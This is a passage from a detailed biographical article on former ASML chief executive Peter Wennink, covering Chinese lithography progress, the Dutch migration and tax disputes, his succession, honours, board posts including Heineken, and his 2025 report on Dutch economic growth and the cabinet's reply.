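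The news surprised some forecasters. A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected Chinese immersion machines to reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Five machines a year is hardly commercial scale, though *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents them as an embarrassment for that forecast. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five with ASML's 130 a year, presumably counting only immersion machines. Even 20 a year would be about 15% of ASML's number.

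François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at the bank UBS, compared China's position with ASML's in 2004, a year after ASML's first working immersion prototype, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. According to the article, this could change within two to five years, once Chinese factories use domestic immersion machines in large numbers. Progress on components may be faster. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older Chinese lithography company, claims that more than 90% of the key parts in its machines for printing chips are Chinese, as DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports. That figure does not measure how well the machines print.

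It's harder to tell how much of this the controls caused. China began a recruitment drive for chip experts abroad in 2019, the year ASML gives for the first EUV restrictions. Aishengna dates from August 2023, after the Dutch immersion rules were published but before they took effect. Both dates fit Wennink's fourth premise. But self-sufficiency in chips was already one of President Xi Jinping's highest priorities, so China would probably have attempted much of this without the controls, perhaps more slowly.

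By late 2026, Wennink seemed to have been right that China would learn to build immersion machines, but it was too early to tell whether he was right about EUV. ASML did not yet face a serious Chinese competitor. It still expected China to account for about 20% of its 2026 sales, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

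ASML was also still using Wennink's argument in October 2026, when Dassen, the finance chief, said that the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. The bill would push allies to tighten their controls further, including on the sale and servicing of immersion machines. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reported that the Dutch government also opposed the bill, for reasons of sovereignty and economic risk. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026).

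### "Fat, dumb and happy"

On 4 September 2023, three days after the Dutch licence requirement took effect, Wennink opened the academic year at Eindhoven University of Technology with a speech about his concern that the Netherlands and Europe were complacent. In the best-known part of the speech, he said he sometimes had the impression that Dutch society was, "as they say 'fat, dumb and happy'".

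The full text, which ASML published as *The bigger the problem, the bigger the innovation* (Wennink, 2023), is mostly about how to organise innovation. Wennink argued that the United States led in digital technology and East Asia in batteries, electric cars and materials, while European politicians preferred isolated fixes that attracted media attention. His example was South Korea, whose president had spent an hour explaining his semiconductor strategy to Wennink and had gone through ASML's whole product range. Wennink couldn't imagine a Dutch prime minister doing that. He asked for closer cooperation between companies, universities and government, and for ministries to stop working separately.

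Computable's *ASML-topman waarschuwt voor Jan Salie-mentaliteit* (2023), whose title refers to a Dutch byword for sluggishness, reported that Wennink also called industry complacent and held it just as responsible as government and science. He dismissed the concern that companies might compromise the integrity of research, saying that ASML had worked closely with the university without doing so. ASML had an interest in such ties. Sterling noted that the company had announced in April that it would build a research centre there for 500 researchers.

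The speech did not mention migrants, foreign students or moving ASML abroad. But at an earlier opening of the academic year, when he chaired the university's supervisory board, Wennink had asked for four times as many new engineers and technicians in the region, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML wants influx of tech talent to quadruple*.

### Migrants, students and tax

By early 2024, when four parties were negotiating a right-wing government, Wennink had made clear that ASML was concerned about cuts to the "30% ruling", a scheme that lets some employees recruited abroad receive up to 30% of their pay tax-free, according to DutchNews.nl's *Ministers set up secret operation to keep ASML in NL* (2024). The company also saw the housing shortage and plans to admit fewer highly skilled migrants from outside the EU as serious problems. About 40% of its 23,000 employees in the Netherlands came from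 abroad. In his 2025 report to the Dutch government, Wennink recommended welcoming foreign students because "we urgently need global talent", according to Cursor's *Wennink advocates for internationalization and innovation*.

Other companies had similar worries. TechLeap, which lobbies for Dutch start-ups and young growth companies, also opposed the tax change. Almost a third of these companies' employees came from abroad. In a survey by the employers' organisation VNO-NCW, 44% of company heads did not consider the Netherlands an attractive place to do business. But their most common complaint was unstable government, which 82% called a problem.

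Supporters of the limits were mostly concerned about effects outside the companies. They argued that rapid population growth worsened the housing shortage and strained public services, and that English-language degree courses filled lecture halls and weakened the position of Dutch in universities. Critics of the tax break objected that a well-paid newcomer could pay less tax than a Dutch colleague in the same job. ASML could not easily dismiss the housing argument, because it complained about the shortage itself and its foreign employees also needed homes.

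Jan van de Streek, a professor of tax law, accused ASML of "crying crocodile tears". In Universiteit Leiden's *ASML threatening to move abroad for no good reason* (2024), he says that the company paid only 15% tax and that special tax advantages for a single company would be unacceptable state aid. This is a good argument against a tax cut for ASML, but it does not really answer Wennink's complaint about the 30% ruling, which concerned employees' tax and also applied to other employers.

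### A threat to leave?

On 6 March 2024 the newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the cabinet had set up a secret "Operation Beethoven" to keep ASML in the Netherlands. Its political sources said that ASML had given ministers a list of demands and confirmed that expanding abroad was an option. ASML declined to comment on "rumours and speculation". Shell and Unilever had already moved their headquarters to Britain, so ministers had reason to take the possibility seriously.

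The Leiden article described this as a threat by Wennink to move abroad, but neither it nor the DutchNews.nl report quotes him making one. Building the next factory in another country is also very different from moving the company. Van Gerven (2025) argues in *ASML boss calls for European pushback against US* that leaving Europe was never realistic for a company with so many European suppliers. In his farewell speech, Rutte said that about 1,600 of ASML's 5,000 suppliers were Dutch, half of them in or around Eindhoven. Expanding elsewhere was more credible, and that possibility gave Wennink bargaining power whether or not he meant it as a threat.

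Later in March the government committed €2.5 billion to infrastructure and education in the Eindhoven area, according to Bloomberg. The plan addressed Wennink's concerns about the region's capacity to grow, and the spending on education could eventually provide some of the engineers he wanted. The government left his objections on migration largely to the coalition negotiators. The plan was named Beethoven, and in April Rutte acknowledged Wennink's years of lobbying in The Hague by joking that "Beethoven wasn't always deaf".

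On 22 April 2024, two days before he retired, Wennink signed a letter of intent with Eindhoven to explore an expansion there. ASML wanted to double its capacity by 2030. His successor, Christophe Fouquet, still had to conclude the deal.

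## Succession, honours and later posts, 2023–2026

### One successor for two presidents

On 30 November 2023 ASML (2023) announced that Wennink and Martin van den Brink would both retire on 24 April 2024, when their terms ended. The Supervisory Board planned to replace both with Christophe Fouquet, then chief business officer. It had to notify the shareholders' meeting of its choice but did not need a vote, so ASML (2024) lists the appointment among the subjects discussed at the meeting, separately from the proposals that shareholders approved.

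Fouquet, who is French, came from the commercial side of the industry. He worked for two American makers of chipmaking equipment, first as a global product manager at Applied Materials and then for five years as marketing director at KLA-Tencor, according to Management Scope's *Christophe Fouquet new CEO of ASML* (2023). He joined ASML in 2008, again in marketing and product management. He joined the Board of Management in 2018, when he took charge of EUV, and became chief business officer in 2022, according to Middleton's *Introducing Christophe Fouquet, ASML's new CEO* (2024). He was therefore responsible for EUV in the years when it began to make substantial money. His four-year term as chief executive runs until 2028.

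Van den Brink called Fouquet a technologist and said he would lead the technology organisation. Van Gerven (2023) therefore wrote in *Christophe Fouquet takes the reins at ASML* that Fouquet would take on the roles of both Wennink and Van den Brink. This was a lot to ask, because Van den Brink had been with ASML since its founding in 1984. The company lightened Wennink's half of the job a little by creating the post of chief customer officer for Jim Koonmen, who had earlier run the light-source maker Cymer. Dealing with customers had been a large part of Wennink's work.

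The Board of Management that took office with Fouquet in April 2024 had no chief technology officer. ASML filled the post in October 2025 with Marco Pieters, who had joined as a software engineer in 1999, the same year as Wennink, and later led the main EUV product line. Pieters joined the Board of Management on 22 April 2026, and ASML (2026) describes him as Van den Brink's successor. ASML again has separate people in charge of the company and its technology, but Pieters did not become a second president, so the joint leadership ended with Wennink and Van den Brink.

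### Honours

Fortune put Wennink on its Businessperson of the Year list in 2020 because he had taken over just as ASML was moving to EUV, which had since sped up the company's growth. Fortune cited third-quarter revenue of $4 billion, which beat expectations, and a 49% rise in profit over twelve months.

The Dutch weekly EW, formerly Elsevier, named Wennink Dutch Person of the Year on 30 November 2023, the day ASML announced his retirement. The magazine presumably chose him before that news was public. *Peter Wennink ontvangt bijzondere, Koninklijke onderscheiding tijdens afscheidssymposium* (2024), a notice from Gemeente Veldhoven, ASML's home municipality, gives the date of the award but not the magazine's reason.

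Wennink received his third and highest honour on 10 April 2024, when Mark Rutte presented him with the insignia of a Grand Officer of the Order of Orange-Nassau at a farewell symposium at ASML. The order recognises long and meritorious service to society, the state or the royal house, according to the Royal House of the Netherlands' *Personal decorations*. Grand Officer is the second-highest of its six classes, below Knight Grand Cross.

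Press reports differed on how rare the second class is. Bits&Chips' *ASML CEO Peter Wennink receives royal decoration*, dated the day after the ceremony, cited the order's website for a total of four civilians since 2000, while Computable called Wennink's award the fifth. The official website, Royal Honours and Decorations, gives the total as four Dutch citizens and names two of them, the former minister Piet Hein Donner and Tjibbe Joustra, a former national coordinator for counterterrorism. Because that number was already online the day after the ceremony, it probably did not yet include Wennink, which would make him the fifth and both reports correct. Only the Knight Grand Cross is rarer for Dutch citizens, and its recipients include former prime ministers.

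The municipality gave both economic and social reasons for the honour. It said Wennink had contributed to ASML's rise to world market leader and so to the Dutch economy. Under his leadership, ASML also set up a foundation and a community programme, which offered technology lessons to more than 180,000 primary school children and sponsored sport and culture. From 2014 the company gave engineering students two-year scholarships for a master's degree, with no obligation to work for ASML. It also helped restart stalled housing projects around its sites for social tenants and first-time buyers, not for its own staff.

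Most of this was ASML's money, and the company had its own reasons to spend it, since it needed engineers and its growth was putting pressure on local housing. But a chief executive has considerable influence over whether a company does such things, and Wennink did some of the work himself. He co-founded a Ronald McDonald House in the region, where families can stay near a child in hospital, and was its treasurer for twelve years. He also donated his fee as chair of the university's supervisory board to the ASML Foundation.

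### Posts outside ASML

Rutte joked that Wennink's outside activities would be a full-time job for most people. The municipality's list gives most of the dates:

| Organisation | Role | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Ronald McDonald House, south-east Brabant | Co-founder and treasurer | 2000–2012 |
| FME, employers' federation for the technology industry | Vice-chair | 2013–April 2024 |
| Eindhoven University of Technology | Member of the supervisory board, then chair | From 2016, chair from September 2020 |
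| Startup Alliance, Eindhoven | Member of the advisory board | From 2016 |
| Eindhovensche Fabrikantenkring, a local manufacturers' circle | Chair, previously ordinary member | Chair from 2019 |
| National Growth Fund | Member of the advisory committee, then vice-chair | From September 2020, vice-chair from February 2023 |
| European Round Table for Industry | Board member | From 2021 |
| Captains of Industry, Eindhoven region | Active member | No dates given |
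| Holland High Tech | Council member | No dates given |

FME had the largest membership of these bodies, with 2,200 companies and 220,000 employees. The National Growth Fund is a government fund for projects meant to raise long-term growth, and its committee advises on which to support. The start date of the university post is approximate, because ASML's *CEO Peter Wennink to become chair of the TU/e Supervisory Board* (2020) says only that he had been a member for over four years by June 2020. This is consistent with the municipality's start date of 2016.

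The posts overlapped with his job in ways that could be awkward. From 2020 he chaired the body that oversees the university while running the region's largest technology company, which wanted to hire the university's graduates and was planning a research centre on its campus. Robert-Jan Smits, the university's president at the time, saw this as an advantage and said it underlined the special ties between the university and local industry. Wennink probably did bring the university useful knowledge, but a supervisor also has to watch for conflicts between the university's interests and the company's.

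He kept several of the posts after retiring from ASML. As of November 2026, the European Round Table for Industry still listed him as chair of both the university's supervisory board and the manufacturers' circle, and as vice-chair of the Growth Fund's committee. The Round Table now lists his membership under Heineken's name.

### Heineken, VDL and Samsung

Wennink joined the Supervisory Board of the brewer Heineken in spring 2024 and soon became vice-chair. In December Heineken (2024) announced that he would take over as chair at the shareholders' meeting in April 2025. His predecessor, Jean-Marc Huët, had served on the board for five years before becoming chair, and Wennink for one.

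His biggest task so far has been to find a chief executive. Dolf van den Brink (not ASML's Martin van den Brink) unexpectedly announced his resignation in January 2026 after six years in charge. He left around the end of May, before a successor had been named, and the uncertainty held down the share price, according to Rumney in *Heineken names outsider Rafael Oliveira as CEO tasked with boosting sales*. On 23 June the board named Rafael Oliveira, who had led the coffee company JDE Peet's since 2024. He was the first outsider to get the job, and the shares rose 3% that day. Heineken (2026) reported that shareholders approved his appointment on 5 August for a four-year term from 1 October.

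ASML's board had announced an internal successor almost five months before the change, whereas Heineken went four months without a permanent chief executive. A surprise resignation explains some of the difference, although a supervisory board is supposed to have candidates in mind for that case too. It is too early to judge the choice of Oliveira, who inherits a plan to cut 6,000 jobs and a forecast decline in world beer demand. Analysts at the bank ING wrote that he would have a lot to prove because he knew neither the company nor the beer industry.

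Wennink's other company posts are closer to his work at ASML. On 1 September 2024 he joined the supervisory board of VDL Groep, an Eindhoven manufacturing group that supplies ASML (Roos, 2024, *Peter Wennink joins supervisory board VDL*). By the end of that year he was also on the advisory board of Samsung Device Solutions, the chip division of one of ASML's largest customers. He also invests in deep-tech start-ups, which build on new science or engineering.

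### The Wennink report

In September 2025 the Dutch government told parliament that it had asked Wennink for advice on improving the investment climate and the country's future earning capacity. The advice was meant to apply to the Netherlands the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Wennink published his 150-page report, *De route naar toekomstige welvaart* ("The route to future prosperity"), on 12 December. In it he argues that the Dutch economy has to grow by at least 1.5% a year, against official forecasts of 0.5% to 0.9%.

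The argument starts with the government's budget. Total government spending is set to rise about twice as fast as revenue, because economic growth is slowing while health care, defence and climate policy will cost more. This would increase the annual deficit from €25 billion in 2025 to €108 billion in 2035. If the government covers this with taxes instead of debt, households will pay for much of it. Wennink's team calculated what that would do to an average household's yearly purchasing power by 2035, in 2025 prices:

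| Economic growth per year | Change in purchasing power |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | –€7,000 |
| 1.1% | –€1,700 |
| 1.5% | about zero |
| 2.0% | +€3,700 |

The 1.5% target is thus the rate at which households break even.

Economic growth can come from more hours of work or from more output per hour. Over the past two decades almost two thirds of Dutch growth came from extra hours, but the workforce is ageing and Wennink expected this source to run out after 2030. The think tank DenkWerk calculated that reaching 1.5% growth through immigration would require net labour migration to rise by 65,000 workers a year. Wennink, who had spent years defending ASML's access to foreign staff, thought this was far more than Dutch society could absorb. The remaining source is productivity, which had grown by only 0.6% a year over the same two decades, compared with 1.8% between 1974 and 2003.

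To raise productivity, companies and the government would have to invest more in research, machines and skills. Two research groups estimated how much extra investment would be needed to reach 1.5% growth. RaboResearch, part of Rabobank, put it at €151 billion by 2035. TNO Vector, part of the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, used a slightly different method and put it at €187 billion, or about €19 billion a year. Most of the money would be private. Wennink also collected 51 investment proposals from companies and research institutions, worth about €126 billion in total. Even if all of them went ahead and all the spending were additional, they would cover only 67% to 83% of the investment needed.

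Wennink supports the estimate by comparing the Netherlands with the United States. Both countries invest about a fifth of their national income, but the Dutch put more of it into buildings. The Americans spend an extra 1.8% of national income on machines, equipment and intellectual property, which for an economy the size of the Netherlands also comes to €19 billion a year. This makes the amount look plausible, but it is weaker evidence that spending it would produce American growth rates. American companies may invest more partly because they have a large technology industry with more to invest in.

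According to a technical footnote in the report, the extra investment cannot permanently raise the growth rate in the models. As the stock of machines and knowledge grows, more money goes into replacing what wears out, and growth falls back. The country stays richer than it would otherwise have been, and growth in the models stays around 1.5% until well after 2040, so this limit makes little practical difference for now.

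The other qualification is that, in the scenarios with growth above 1.1%, Wennink's team assumed that part of public spending would not grow along with the economy. But when productivity raises wages in companies, teachers and nurses usually expect higher pay too, and state pensions tend to follow wages. If the government allowed these increases, they would use up much of the extra revenue. The break-even point of 1.5% therefore depends partly on politicians restraining spending, which investment can't bring about. Wennink acknowledges this and adds that the percentage is not a law of nature.

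### Critics and the cabinet's reply

Critics attacked the report from opposite sides. *De route naar nieuwe welvaart*, a commentary on the Dutch opinion site Wynia's Week, called it state capitalism at the citizen's expense. That label goes too far, because Wennink expected private investors to choose and pay for most of the projects, but he did want the government to steer the economy towards highly productive activities. He asked for a national investment bank with €10 billion to €20 billion in capital and an innovation agency with €2 billion. He also wanted at least €19 billion to €62 billion of public money over ten years for basics such as the electricity grid, where more than 14,000 companies and organisations were waiting for a connection.

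The FNV, one of the main trade union federations, agreed that the country needed more investment but objected to proposals on severance pay, dismissal law and sick pay. The unions also complained that Wennink had not consulted them. The complaint seems fair, because he recommended reforming social security in consultation with unions and employers.

Politically the timing was good. D66 and CDA, two parties then negotiating a coalition, already wanted to invest heavily in research and innovation, as Cursor reported. The new cabinet sent parliament its formal reply on 10 July 2026. The Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie op het rapport van Peter Wennink* (2026) calls his advice an important source of inspiration, but the cabinet followed it more closely on aims than on money:

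| Wennink's advice | The cabinet's reply |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5% growth a year | Adopted as a policy aim |
| Investment bank with €10–20 billion in capital | A national investment institution in preparation, no amount given |
| Agency for breakthrough innovation, up to €2 billion | A national agency for disruptive innovation, no amount given |
| Focus on four domains: digital technology and AI, security, energy and climate, life sciences | Focus on six markets, including chips and machine building |
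| Committee led by the prime minister, plus an independent commissioner | A taskforce |
| Let public debt rise for investments with proven returns | Spending, debt and deficit to stay within EU limits |

The last row shows the main disagreement. Wennink thought there was room to borrow because Dutch public debt, at 45% of national income, was far below the EU limit of 60%. But the EU also limits the annual deficit to 3%, and Wennink himself projected that the deficit would grow quickly even without new investment. The cabinet preferred to make room by restraining other spending, which he had also recommended.

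The cabinet was more generous in its reply to two of Wennink's older concerns. It promised to keep the tax scheme for employees recruited abroad, which ASML had defended in 2024, and to reverse cuts to education. It also set aside €20 billion for nature restoration, farming and related measures, partly to stop nitrogen rules from blocking construction.

Four days later the consultancy Public Matters pointed out in a blog post, *Future earning capacity requires more than a new taskforce* (2026), that the cabinet had postponed many decisions until later in the year. Prime minister Rob Jetten's government had no majority in parliament, so it needed opposition votes to pay for its plans. Wennink stayed involved, and in November 2026 the European Round Table for Industry listed him as the government's special adviser on investment and innovation.
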